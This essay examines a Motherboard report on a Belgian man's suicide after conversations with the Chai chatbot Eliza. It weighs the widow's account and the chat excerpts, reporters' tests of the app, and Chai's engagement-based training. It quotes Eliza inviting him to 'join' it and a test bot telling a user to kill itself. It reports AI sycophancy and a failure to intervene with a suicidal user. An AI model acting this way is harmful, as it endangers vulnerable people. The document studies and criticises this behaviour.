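# Chloe Xiang's Motherboard report on a Belgian man's suicide after conversations with the Chai chatbot Eliza

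## What Motherboard reported and where the story came from

*'He Would Still Be Here'* is a news article by Chloe Xiang about a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Motherboard, Vice's technology section, published it on 30 March 2023. Eliza was a character on Chai, an app for companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or characters to talk to rather than as tools for tasks. Xiang's central claim is that Eliza encouraged the man to kill himself. She bases this on what his widow said and on chat logs the widow gave to La Libre, a Belgian newspaper. La Libre called the couple Pierre and Claire, partly to protect their children, and Xiang kept those names.

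Xiang was covering AI for Motherboard that spring. Her Vice author page, *Chloe Xiang*, lists stories from around the same time on OpenAI's new model GPT-4 and on a chatbot experiment by Koko, a mental health nonprofit. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, keeps the full text of her article on Pierre's death alongside La Libre's original interview.

### The chain of reporting

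The story reached the press after Claire's father emailed Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethical and legal side of AI at Vlerick Business School, about his son-in-law's death. He had watched her discuss ChatGPT on *Terzake*, a programme of the Flemish broadcaster VRT, where she argued that the public should be able to demand more accountability from the technology giants. De Ketelaere met Claire and her parents and put them in touch with La Libre, a French-language daily, which interviewed the family for about two hours and read the chatbot conversations. La Libre published *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) on 28 March.

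De Ketelaere also sat in on that interview. Lovens (2023) mentions this in the introduction to *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, a separate interview with her that La Libre ran the same day. De Ketelaere had brought the case to the newspaper and also explained it to readers, so she wasn't an outside reviewer of the evidence, though that doesn't make her wrong.

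Other Belgian outlets quickly picked up the story. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* and an article in The Brussels Times mostly retold the interview and added a reaction from Mathieu Michel, the state secretary for digitalisation, who had already spoken with the family. Le Soir, another French-language paper, got a comment from Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven. De Standaard's reporters went further and tried the app themselves for *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023). They had written to one of Chai's founders at the end of the previous week, so they must have been working on Chai before La Libre's interview came out.

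Xiang's article followed two days after La Libre's, and everything in it about Pierre is second-hand. His fear of climate change, his isolation, Eliza's messages and Claire's words all come from La Libre, which Xiang credits. She reports no interview with Claire, and no one at Motherboard appears to have read the logs. Her summary leaves out La Libre's passage on a difficult period a year earlier, when Pierre saw an emergency psychiatrist. Dewitte's remark about "an extremely strong emotional dependence" comes from Le Soir. AlterNet's *Widow says AI chatbot encouraged husband to commit suicide* repeated it from Xiang's article.

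Motherboard added an interview with Chai's co-founders, William Beauchamp and Thomas Rialan, and a test in which the app produced harmful material about suicide. Neither depends on La Libre. The test is evidence of how the app behaved with a reporter at the end of March 2023, not of what it had sent to Pierre.

Xiang's article quotes a warning that Emily M. Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, gave Motherboard for an earlier article, Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). The earlier article was about Koko, which had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to help write supportive messages to about 4,000 people. Bender argued that such programs generate plausible text with no empathy and no grasp of the situation they are in, that people nevertheless assign meaning to the text, and that throwing such a program into sensitive situations "is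 to take unknown risks". Xiang states in the same sentence as the quotation that Bender had been asked about Koko, but a quick reader could easily take it for a comment on the Belgian man's death.

The general part of Bender's warning applies to Chai, since the same kind of program produced Eliza's messages. But Koko had humans supervising what the model wrote, and much of Bender's criticism concerned an organisation that experimented on people seeking help without careful ethical review. Chai never offered that kind of help, and Pierre brought his distress to an entertainment app. In that respect Chai is a harder case than Koko, because a rule about mental health services wouldn't obviously have covered it.

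### Chai and the model behind Eliza

Chai's slogan was "Chat with AI bots" according to Vice, and "Chat with AI friends" according to De Standaard. The app offered ready-made characters with labels such as "possessive girlfriend" and "your goth friend". Users could also make their own by writing the character's first message, some facts for it to remember and a prompt to shape the conversation. De Standaard's reporters could send 70 messages a day for free, but the app kept pushing them to subscribe for 14 euros a month. Its developer, Chai Research, was based in Palo Alto, California, and had only a handful of employees.

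Beauchamp told Xiang that the app had 5 million users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper by the company's own staff and collaborators, reports "millions" of daily users, which is a stronger claim. Both figures come from the company, and they may not measure the same thing.

Chai's default character was named Eliza. A search for the name also brought up several Elizas that users had made, each with a different personality. Xiang doesn't specify which one Pierre talked to, so it is unclear whether Chai or another user wrote the description that shaped his Eliza.

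Each of these characters was a persona that the same underlying model could play when prompted, not a separate program. The model was a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it is given. If that text describes a jealous girlfriend and ends with a message from the user, a plausible continuation is whatever a jealous girlfriend might write back. The model can write this without being jealous, as long as its training text included enough examples of how jealous people talk.

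Chai built its model from GPT-J, an open-source language model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). EleutherAI's *GPT-J* page describes it as the largest publicly available model in the style of GPT-3 when it was released in 2021. Because GPT-J was open source, a very small company could modify it. Chai did so by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen text to change how it responds. In the version that Irvine and colleagues describe, that text was novels and other literature. They had found that standard conversational data led to "bland and uninteresting responses", while fiction, with its dialogue and screenplay, led to more captivating ones.

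That choice of text may explain something that troubled De Ketelaere. In the logs, she noticed exclamation marks and phrases like "Oh, God no…", and she told Lovens that someone was evidently having fun with Pierre through the chatbot. She first thought developers were typing messages live. After reading the developers' online discussions, she concluded instead that they were importing pieces of human conversation to make the bot seem like a person. She had a point about outside influence, since Chai let its users write a persona's character. But a model fine-tuned on fiction will produce such exclamations on its own, so they are weak evidence of human involvement. Xiang doesn't take up the theory and looks instead to the company's training. Rialan told her that Chai itself did the work of making the model more emotional and engaging.

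The article has a few errors. It prints Rialan's name as "Rianlan", though the company's paper spells it "Rialan". It first describes the model as based on an "open-source GPT-4 alternative", which makes Eliza's underlying system sound much more capable than it was. GPT-J predates GPT-4 by about two years and follows the pattern of GPT-3. Xiang later calls it an alternative to OpenAI's GPT models, which is accurate. The article also calls EleutherAI a "firm", which it was not. According to EleutherAI, it began in July 2020 as an online chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, and it became a non-profit research institute in early 2023.

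It is less clear whether the founders had applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, as they told Xiang. That method adjusts a model towards replies that people prefer. Irvine and colleagues describe a lighter method, which doesn't change the model. The model drafts several replies, a second model scores them, and the app sends the best one. Chai may have used reinforcement learning from human feedback elsewhere.

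None of this affects the claim about Pierre. Parts of the Belgian press had initially made a worse mistake. La Libre's interview with Claire attributed Eliza to "ChatGPT technology", although Lovens named GPT-J on the same day. The Brussels Times had to correct a statement that OpenAI had developed the chatbot's technology.

### Xiang's argument and the ELIZA effect

Xiang uses the case to argue against chatbots that present themselves as having feelings. She writes that Eliza could not feel anything but still sent Pierre messages that feigned love and jealousy, and that people give such messages meaning and bond with the sender. The article mostly implies, rather than states, that this bond makes an isolated and frightened person take what the chatbot says more seriously, including encouragement to die. Xiang adds that the developers of ChatGPT and Google's Bard train them not to pose as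 emotional beings because this is misleading and potentially harmful. If so, Eliza could also have been designed not to present itself that way.

Her other examples are decent evidence that people get attached to chatbots and that the attachment can matter a great deal to them, but Pierre's case is the article's only evidence that attachment can lead to suicide. Beauchamp told her that some users asked to marry their chatbot. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had unsettled many people that winter with lines such as "I want to be alive". The most serious comparison is Replika, a competitor of Chai. Some of its users had mental health crises after the company restricted erotic roleplay, but they were hurt by losing a companion they had come to depend on, not by anything the companion urged them to do.

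Xiang connects the bond to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute understanding and feeling to a program that produces human-like text. The effect is named after ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. Chai's persona has the same name but is otherwise unrelated to that program.

The original ELIZA was not trained on text. As Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA*, the program scanned a typed sentence for keywords and picked the highest-ranked one. A rule attached to that keyword split the sentence into parts, and a second rule built a reply from some of them. In Weizenbaum's example, "I am very unhappy these days", the program matched "I am" and put "How long have you been" in front of the remaining words, whatever they were. When it found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

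Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without it appearing strange. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. Weizenbaum pointed out that speakers supply this assumption themselves, along with the insight and background knowledge they credit to their partner.

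David Berry's *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's later recollection of being startled by how quickly and deeply users became emotionally involved with his program. Berry also gives the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1995 definition of the ELIZA effect: people read "far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer has strung together. Xiang stretches the term somewhat when she applies it to love as well as understanding, though Weizenbaum had seen both in his users. She also quotes his line that no computer "can be made to confront genuine human problems in human terms". It is not from the 1966 paper; Today in Science History attributes it to a later book.

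Xiang could have made more of the comparison with 1966, which supports her case. Weizenbaum's program mostly turned people's own sentences into questions, with an occasional stock phrase of sympathy, and they confided in it anyway. A model fine-tuned on novels and prompted to play a devoted partner gives the user far more to respond to, and it can declare love before the user does.

99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* raises an objection to this line of thought in connection with Allison Darcy, founder of the company that makes the mental health chatbot Woebot. People who talk to chatbots may be playing, in a sense, fascinated by the exchange without being fooled by it. That sounds right for plenty of the people who opened Chai to chat with a "rockstar boyfriend". It doesn't fit Pierre well if La Libre is right that he had come to believe, through Eliza, that artificial intelligence would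 save the planet.

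## What the widow's account and the chat logs can show

### Pierre before Eliza

Pierre probably had faith in artificial intelligence before he began talking to Eliza. Claire told La Libre that he had stopped believing in any human solution to global warming and had put all his hopes in technology and AI, and the newspaper places this before he started using the chatbot. But the article ends by stating that he acquired his conviction about AI through Eliza. Both could be partly true if Eliza strengthened a hope he already had.

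Claire is the source for most of Pierre's history. The couple were in their thirties, had been married for several years and had two young children. He worked as a researcher in the health sector, and his employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate. Everything was fine, she said, until about two years before the interview. Then the results of his latest publication disappointed him, he put the thesis aside, and he began reading about climate change as thoroughly as he did everything else. He always kept *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on resources and population, within reach. The reading became an obsession. He withdrew from his family and became very religious.

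During a difficult period about a year before Pierre's death, Claire pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe any treatment and, as Claire remembers it, told him he was "an original". Pierre's condition therefore alarmed his wife long before he used Chai, so Eliza can't have started his crisis. But the psychiatrist's decision also suggests that he wasn't gravely ill at the time. La Libre also reports that Pierre saw a psychiatrist from time to time, but not why or since when.

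### Six weeks of conversations

Pierre told Claire that Eliza was a chatbot from an American start-up and that she shouldn't worry, so he knew, at least at the beginning, that he was talking to software. Claire paid little attention at first. As the days went by, he typed more and more frantically on his phone and laptop, until there was nothing left for him except Eliza. Claire compared Eliza to a drug in which he took refuge morning and evening. Claire learned what he had been discussing with the chatbot only after his death, when the family found the conversations saved on his devices.

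De Ketelaere told Lovens that the early exchanges were fairly standard for a chatbot, and La Libre describes a rational discussion of overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what technology could do about them. Later the replies became stranger. In La Libre's reading of the logs, Eliza had an answer to every question, went along with Pierre's reasoning almost every time, never contradicted him and seemed to push him deeper into his worries. When he wondered what would become of his wife and children, Eliza replied that they were dead. It wrote that it would stay with him "forever" and that they would live together in paradise. De Ketelaere mentions another message, in which Eliza told Pierre that he had to separate his mind from his body.

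In La Libre's account, Pierre asks Eliza whether he loves Claire more than the chatbot, and Eliza answers, "I feel that you love me more than her." Some retellings leave out his question. Belga News Agency says Eliza tried to convince him that he loved it more, and Xiang quotes the line in Motherboard as an example of feigned jealousy and love. The reply is disturbing with or without the question. But since the model continued whatever text it was given, Eliza's messages probably became more mystical as Pierre's did, and each reply then gave him something more mystical to respond to. Anyone who reads only Eliza's messages could easily think the program was pursuing a plan.

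By Claire's account, the idea of a sacrifice also came from Pierre. At some point he offered to give up his life, and in return Eliza was to look after the planet and use AI to rescue humanity. La Libre doesn't print Eliza's answer. That is probably the most serious gap in the published logs, because the answer would show whether the chatbot accepted the offer, avoided it or replied too vaguely to tell. Belga reports only that Eliza did not try to dissuade him from acting on his suicidal thoughts.

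*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), a paper on why people believe chatbots are conscious, assumes that Pierre sacrificed himself in return for Eliza's promise to save the planet. It infers that he must have believed, at least implicitly, that the chatbot was conscious. But La Libre prints no such promise. Expecting an AI to rescue humanity also requires believing only that it is powerful, not that it is conscious.

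Pierre's last conversation with Eliza is better evidence for the paper's view, because he asks the chatbot for a hug. La Libre prints thirteen short messages from this conversation, seven of them Eliza's. Eliza asks why he did not act sooner if he wanted to die, and he answers that he probably wasn't ready. It asks whether he had been suicidal before. He replies that he had been once, after a Bible verse that he took for a sign from Eliza. Eliza then asks, "But you still want to join me?" He says yes and asks for the hug, and Eliza agrees. In these messages, Eliza never tries to slow him down or point him towards another person.

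Parts of this exchange are hard to interpret. Eliza refers to an act of self-harm as if Pierre had already told it about one, and he doesn't correct it. La Libre does not explain whether this was an earlier attempt, something that had just happened, or something the model invented and he went along with. The remark about the sign is also unclear. If Pierre had been suicidal only once before, and Eliza had prompted it, then that episode came after he started using the app, which would considerably strengthen the case against the chatbot. But he may have connected an older episode to the sign only in hindsight, and what he told Eliza is not a medical history. The exact wording is also uncertain, since the English versions are translations and differ slightly. Belga has "heaven" where Xiang has "paradise".

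### Whether someone was manipulating him

De Ketelaere argued in her interview with Lovens that people were manipulating Pierre through Eliza. If she was right, the case would have human culprits, and we would learn much less from it about what a chatbot can do unaided.

She relied partly on Eliza's human-sounding replies, which a model fine-tuned on fiction could produce by itself. She also relied on what she had found out about the developers of Chai's characters. She described a community that was there to have fun, with members in England, India and the United States, one of whom called himself "Pervert Bully".

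Since any Chai user could write characters, some of these "developers" may have been customers. Whoever wrote the description of Pierre's Eliza may well have made it more possessive, and would bear some responsibility for that. But this doesn't show that anyone was toying with Pierre in particular. De Ketelaere herself reported a rule against developers writing messages in real time. She gave Lovens no evidence that anyone had broken it, had read Pierre's conversations, or even knew he existed. The username is unpleasant but proves very little. She also said this took place on "the dark web", whereas De Standaard's reporters had downloaded the app.

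Another of her clues was that Eliza claimed to remember earlier discussions with Pierre. She called this a lie, because a chatbot does not remember. She was right that the model has no memories like a person's, but an app can feed it earlier messages together with the new one. Even a false claim to remember could come from the chatbot without a human writing it, since it could imitate characters in novels and screenplays, who often talk about their shared past.

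She came close to a weaker, more defensible claim when she said that chatbots manipulate users. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) finds that the various definitions of manipulation all involve influencing someone's choice through deception or trickery. Krook thinks the danger is especially acute when the two sides' purposes differ, for example when the user seeks emotional support and the chatbot serves a company's profits. This fits Chai, which had tuned its model to be engaging. Krook also argues that people can be harmed this way even if they know they are talking to an AI, as Pierre did. It is debatable whether "manipulation" is the right word when nobody intended what happened to him. Still, Chai's design explains the published messages better than a hidden intent to torment him does.

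### Three claims about Eliza's part in his death

The accusation against Eliza is that it failed to intervene, that it reinforced Pierre's thinking, and that he would have lived without it. The evidence is strong for the first claim, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

The last exchange directly shows Eliza failing to intervene. De Ketelaere said that the chat should have stopped, or warned Pierre, as soon as the word suicide came up, and that it carried on as if nothing had happened. Thirteen messages can't rule out that Eliza responded better on another day. La Libre concluded that Eliza did nothing at all to prevent his death, presumably based on everything the newspaper read, but it doesn't say whether it read all six weeks of the conversation.

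Readers have to rely mostly on La Libre's description of the logs and the few lines it printed for evidence of the reinforcement. That is still much better than someone's memory of a conversation, and the printed lines fit the description. Dewitte's remark in Le Soir about emotional dependence, meaning that Pierre relied on the chatbot for comfort and found it hard to give up, also supports the description, as does Claire's comparison with a drug. Dewitte also said that the conversation history included concrete exchanges about how to carry out a suicide. This would be worse than anything La Libre printed, though it is unclear from Xiang's quotation in Motherboard how much of the history Dewitte had seen.

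Dewitte also said that the dependence had led Pierre to suicide, but the evidence for that is weaker. Claire said Pierre was so isolated in his anxiety, and so desperate for a way out, that the chatbot came as a breath of fresh air. If he was already getting worse, his decline could have caused both his dependence on Eliza and his suicide, even if Eliza then sped up that decline.

The full, dated logs could show whether Pierre's despair deepened after particular replies or was there from the first week, which the last exchange alone can't show. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on assessing the mental health safety of chatbots, argues that the risk develops over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. It lists compulsive use, withdrawal from human contact and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot among the less obvious harms. Claire describes all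 three, although Pierre had begun to withdraw before he started talking to Eliza.

Claire has no doubt that her husband would still be alive without Eliza. Her opinion deserves weight because she knew him better than anyone else who has spoken about the case. She had watched him live with severe anxiety for two years, and then he died within six weeks of starting to use the chatbot. But she didn't see the conversations as they happened, and nobody could observe what he would have done without them. La Libre adds that the psychiatrist whom Pierre saw from time to time felt the same way. A doctor who knew his history could be the best witness, but the newspaper doesn't name him, quote him or give his reasons, and it is unclear whether he had read the chats. Belga News Agency's summary calls him the psychiatrist "who treated her husband", which makes his involvement sound closer than La Libre's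 wording does.

Tim Verheyden, who covers technology's effects on society for VRT, objected to the causal claim the week after La Libre published its interview. VRT and the magazine Knack had known about the case for weeks. Before a possible interview with Claire, VRT asked the AI expert acting as the family's intermediary about the company behind the chatbot, and whether Pierre had had psychological problems before Eliza, might have been psychotic or was taking psychiatric medication. VRT was told that such questions were intrusive and sensational, and that what mattered was preventing another case. It stayed out of the interview because it would not get its answers, and by then it was no longer welcome. Verheyden concluded that a direct link between the chats and the suicide remained hard to prove. He wrote that the printed excerpt showed at most that the chatbot had not stopped Pierre.

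He was right about the proof, and VRT asked the right questions, but he understated how serious the excerpt is. Asking a suicidal man whether he still wants to "join" you, after promising him a life together in paradise, is worse than failing to stop him, because it gives him a reason to die.

The family also had good reasons to refuse. Claire told La Libre that she wanted to protect her children from the media and to keep other people from going through what her husband had. Neither aim required her to give a broadcaster his medical history, and her refusal is not evidence that she was hiding a diagnosis. La Libre reports that the family avoided no questions in its interview with the paper, but it published nothing about a diagnosis or medication. De Standaard mentioned a history of psychological difficulties without giving details.

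Others have since offered diagnoses. AlterNet wrote that Pierre suffered from severe depression. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which simulates harmful conversations based on real cases, classifies his case as psychosis. La Libre's article supports neither label. The difference matters because psychiatrists don't yet know how often chatbots bring on a new illness and how often they worsen an existing one, as Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) point out in a case report on psychosis (the first author's surname is a coincidence). An earlier illness wouldn't rule out harm from Eliza, since a chatbot that agrees with everything is presumably most dangerous to someone who is already unwell. But it would raise the question of whether better treatment could also have saved him.

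An official inquiry might have settled some of this. Krook mentions Pierre alongside a British teenager who had been exposed to more than 20,000 recommended images and videos about self-harm. A coroner found that the recommender system had contributed to her death. For Pierre, Krook cites only La Libre's interview, and neither La Libre nor Xiang reports an inquest. *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, states that the death "directly resulted" from the chatbot's involvement. But an AI system generated that explanation, and the site warns readers not to report its contents as the OECD's official view. The date of Pierre's death is not public because Claire preferred not to give it, and La Libre doesn't report how long after Eliza's last message he died.

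## How reporters tested the app and how Chai responded

In late March and early April 2023, reporters from De Standaard, Vice's Motherboard and Business Insider tested Chai, which anyone could download, to see what it wrote to a user who seemed suicidal. They could not rerun Pierre's conversations with Eliza.

### Three newspaper tests

De Standaard's test came closest to Pierre's situation. Before Chai had added any warning, the reporters created a chatbot called Shirley and, pretending to be depressed, told it about their negative feelings. Shirley tried to cheer them up a few times, then suggested they quit their job. When they rejected that, it suggested they become a criminal. They asked what it had in mind, and it proposed killing someone, then said they had better kill themselves. When they asked whether it meant this, it answered, "If you want to die, go ahead." The app never referred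 them to a helpline, in this conversation or in their earlier ones about suicide.

This is the most worrying of the three results because, in the part the newspaper printed, the chatbot, Shirley, brings up the user's death without being asked. But Shirley was flippant and jumped from one bad idea to the next, while Eliza was affectionate and built on what Pierre had written. The reporters had also chosen Shirley's personality themselves, and their article doesn't describe it.

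After Chai introduced its fix, Xiang tested the app for Vice and still obtained very harmful material about suicide. She writes that this took "very little prompting" and also that Motherboard explicitly asked the chatbot to help the user die. These descriptions are consistent, since one blunt request is very little prompting. Her test shows that the model complied with a request it should have refused, but not that it would urge suicide on someone who hadn't asked. She doesn't report whether a helpline text appeared under the harmful replies.

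Business Insider looked at the warning itself. In the test it published on 4 April, the warning appeared about one time in three.

The three results went from no warnings to some, but they are weak evidence of a partial improvement because the reporters asked the chatbot different things and Chai was changing the app between their tests. Each test also involved few conversations, and the model's replies are partly random, so the same messages could have led to a different reply. A reporter who plays a suicidal user knows which answer would make a story and may steer towards it, even unintentionally.

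Still, the tests make La Libre's account of the logs easier to believe. Chai's model could encourage a user to die, and nothing in the app reliably prevented it. A few test conversations can't show how often this happened to ordinary users.

### When Chai added the crisis message

Late in the week before La Libre published its interview, De Standaard sent Rialan a screenshot of one of his chatbots urging the reporters to kill themselves. He replied that the bots were meant to be friends, that nobody had intended any harm, and that Chai was a very small team working hard on safety. A few days later he sent a screenshot of the crisis message, which tells users to contact a helpline when a conversation mentions suicide. The screenshot was meant to prove that the message had been running since Monday, 27 March.

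La Libre published its interview with Claire the next day, 28 March. The English copy in the AI Incident Database links to a separate La Libre article from the same day about the founder's reaction to the newspaper's investigation. So Chai was already responding to at least two Belgian newspapers by the day the story broke.

Beauchamp told Vice that "the second we heard about this", meaning Pierre's death, the team had worked around the clock to build the feature. He didn't say when that was. If Chai learned of the death from journalists that week, it reacted within days. But De Standaard's screenshot could also have prompted the fix, since it was reason enough to act even without a death. The newspaper doesn't mention whether it told Rialan about Pierre when it sent the picture.

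A handful of people built the message in a few days, so Chai could have added it earlier. The platform had been running since 5 May 2022, according to *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), a paper by the company's staff. It went almost eleven months without a crisis message, although most social networks already directed suicidal users to help. Chai did have a filter for sexually explicit messages, which users could turn off, so it had already thought about screening what its chatbots wrote.

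The crisis message is a modest safeguard. Beauchamp compared it to the help texts that appear under posts on Twitter and Instagram. In the example he sent to Vice, a user asks a persona named Emiko what it thinks of suicide, and Emiko replies with a hotline and the comment "It's pretty bad if you ask me". The help texts on social networks accompany something another person wrote, but Chai's accompanies a message from the company's own model, which may encourage suicide again in its next reply. Someone as attached to a persona as Pierre was would probably listen to the persona over a standard notice.

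### What Chai had trained its chatbots to do

Rialan told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model for Pierre's death, since Chai itself had made the model more "emotional, fun and engaging". His claim is credible because he had little to gain from making it. Chai had also publicly described part of its work on the model in a March 2023 paper by Irvine and colleagues.

The company wanted to know which replies keep people interested. Paying human judges to rate replies is slow and expensive, so it used the behaviour of its users instead. In the simplest version, a reply counts as engaging if the user keeps writing afterwards. Number the chatbot's replies in a conversation from 1 to n, and let K be the number of further user messages that a reply needs in order to count. Reply i then gets the label

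yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ n − K, and yᵢ = 0 if i > n − K.

The formula in the paper accidentally gives one reply both labels, but the text is clear that with K = 1 only the last reply gets a 0.

Chai then used millions of replies with such labels to train its reward model, the smaller second model that scores possible replies. It reads a candidate reply rᵢ together with the recent conversation and estimates how likely the reply is to be engaging:

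R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ and the messages before it).

The app drafts four replies and sends the one with the highest score. Drafting eight or sixteen made conversations even longer, but it cost more and the slower replies discouraged users, so Chai stayed with four.

Pierre's last exchange with Eliza illustrates the labelling rule. The printed excerpt has seven messages from Eliza. With K = 1, the first six, including "But you still want to join me?", are labelled 1, or engaging, because Pierre replied to each. The seventh is not, assuming the conversation ended where the excerpt does. With K = 2, which worked better in Chai's tests, five of the seven count as engaging. There is no evidence that Chai used this conversation for training, and it is unknown which version of the model Pierre was talking to.

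The rule doesn't account for why someone keeps writing. A user who is enjoying a story and a user who is too frightened to put the phone down produce the same labels. The rule can even penalise the best reply. If a chatbot persuades a desperate man to close the app and wake his wife, that reply gets a 0 because the conversation ends. In several of the tests, the reward model also read only the last 256 tokens, or perhaps 200 words, so it couldn't use what a user had confided the day before.

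Chai measured the effect with A/B tests, which give different versions of an app to randomly chosen groups of users. Irvine and colleagues report that reward models made conversations up to 70% longer. In a thirty-day test, they compared three reward models with a version of the app that had none. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. The second predicted whether the user would accept the reply rather than press a button for a different one. The third predicted whether the user would do both. They measured retention as the share of new users who came back on the thirtieth day.

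| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so the last figure could mean that 13 users in a hundred came back instead of 10. The margins of error on retention are around 4.5 percentage points, so the effect is clear in every row. But the released paper has the letter X in place of several other results, so it may not have been checked carefully.

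The model that prolonged conversations the most improved retention the least. Much of the gain in retention apparently came from sending replies that users didn't reject. Rewarding such replies may fit what La Libre found in the logs, where Eliza almost never contradicted Pierre, better than rewarding endless conversation does, though it sounds more innocent. A user who wants agreement can ask for a new reply whenever the chatbot disagrees, so a system that learns to avoid such requests will probably disagree less. This is a guess, since Chai didn't measure how often its chatbots agreed with people.

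A later outside test was more favorable to Chai. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly with a companion chatbot and then says goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. They looked for replies that used emotional pressure to delay the user, such as guilt or hints of something still to tell. Chai's chatbots sent such replies in 13.5% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika and 59% for PolyBuzz. Only Flourish, a wellness app, did better, with none.

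Chai's 2023 rule would count a reply of this kind as engaging whenever it kept the user talking, as such replies often do. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who got a teasing "before you go" sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.2 after a neutral goodbye. So either Chai's method never led its chatbots to use such replies much, or the company had changed its approach by 2025. However, the simulated users weren't in distress, so the test doesn't show how Chai would have treated someone like Pierre.

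### Chai's own safety research

Chai's staff published two papers on safety in the months after the story broke. Neither discusses Pierre's death or what a chatbot should write to a suicidal user.

In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (April 2023), Lu, Korshuk and colleagues tested whether Chai would lose users by making its chatbots safer. Chai's app lets people rewrite a chatbot's replies. The company trained a "safe" model only on edits that passed a filter, and an "unsafe" model on all of them. Compared with a model trained only on novels and literature, the safe model raised 30-day retention by 20.6% and the unsafe one by 27.6%. The unsafe model did best, with a 34.5% increase, when Chai added a second filter that rejected unsafe messages while the app was running.

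The company concluded that moderation can be good for business. The last result supports this, because the same model kept more users with the filter than without it. However, the safe model kept fewer users than the unsafe one, though it also had fewer edits to learn from, which may explain some of the difference. The paper gives no margins of error for its retention figures.

Chai's definition of "safe" matters more for a case like Pierre's. The paper lists the training-data filter's categories as hate, sexual content and violence, each with a more serious subcategory. It doesn't list self-harm, although Chai's June paper includes it among the categories of the same OpenAI moderation tool. A message that lovingly invited someone to die could have passed this filter. The paper doesn't specify what the second filter rejected.

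The June paper, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, does cover self-harm, but its measure of safety is crude. Lu and colleagues made a list of unsafe words and calculated the share of words in a day's conversations that were on it. They report that this share fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and conclude that the model "is safe to be deployed in real-world settings".

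A word count can't support that conclusion. "But you still want to join me?" presumably contains no listed word, while a reply urging a user to tell a doctor about his suicidal thoughts might well contain one, which would make the app look less safe. The measure is also an average over a large amount of text. By the paper's figures, Chai hosted about 2 million conversations a day averaging 500 words each, or roughly a billion words a day, so six weeks of messages to one man would make no visible difference.

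Another measure in the framework is more promising. Before a new persona goes public, Chai feeds it thousands of old conversations, has a classifier check its replies, and blocks the persona if too much looks unsafe. This tests what the persona writes, so it could catch one that tells users to kill themselves, if the classifier also detects mildly worded encouragement.

Lu and colleagues also write that Chai stores every conversation and periodically reviews some of them. If Chai was already storing conversations in early 2023, it had everything Eliza wrote to Pierre and could have checked the family's account. Neither founder comments on the content of those messages in De Standaard's or Motherboard's article.

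### Later tests of companion chatbots

Researchers have since tested companion chatbots much more systematically, though mostly not Chai. Brewster and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, simulated teenagers in crisis. They analysed 75 conversations with 25 chatbots, 15 of them companions, according to HealthDay's *companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025). Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that the companions did worse than general assistants on all five measures, including referral to help. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, found that 35.7% of Character.ai's replies to nine simulated users were harmful, mostly through warm, unqualified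 agreement much like that in La Libre's description of Eliza. The largest suicide test, by Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, used another AI model to judge 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, against 5.0 for four general models. One of those four, Grok 4.3, was about as harmful as Replika, so being sold as a companion doesn't fully explain the harmful behaviour. Neither of these 2026 studies included Chai. The Australian regulator eSafety did question Chai and three similar services, and reported in 2026 that most of the four failed to refer users to support when they wrote about suicide or self-harm. But eSafety relied on the companies' answers, and Chai may not be among the services that failed.

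## How the story was used and changed afterwards

### The Belgian response and the EU's AI Act

Mathieu Michel, the Belgian state secretary for digitalisation, treated Pierre's death mainly as a question of who was responsible. On the day La Libre published its interview, he called the case "a serious precedent". According to The Brussels Times, he wanted to identify the responsibilities behind such an event and warned that no technology should lead "content publishers" to shirk their own responsibility.

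"Publisher" fits Chai better than it fits a social network, which mostly passes on what its users write, because Chai's own model generated Eliza's messages. But Chai built that model on one EleutherAI had released, and another user may have written the persona. Michel doesn't explain in his published remarks how to divide responsibility among them.

Michel had set up a working group to study the draft of the EU's AI Act and propose changes. According to Belga News Agency, he also intended to act against the misuse of artificial intelligence. "Misuse" is an odd word for this case, because Pierre used the app for what Chai offered, which was talking to a companion.

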